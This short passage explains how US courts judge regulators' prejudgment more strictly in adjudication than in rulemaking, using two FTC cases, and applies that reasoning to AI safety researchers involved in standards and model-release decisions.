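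Opinions are different from paid ties, and American courts have judged them more strictly when a regulator is deciding a case than when she is making a rule. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission should not have taken part in a case against a finishing school, because he had given a speech that seemed to prejudge it. In 1979 the same court let a later chairman, Michael Pertschuk, help to make a rule on advertising to children, although he had strongly criticised such advertising. It would have disqualified him only on clear evidence of an "unalterably closed mind". By the same reasoning, a researcher who has called for stricter safety standards could help to write them, but she should stay out of the decision on a particular model if she has said that it must never be released.
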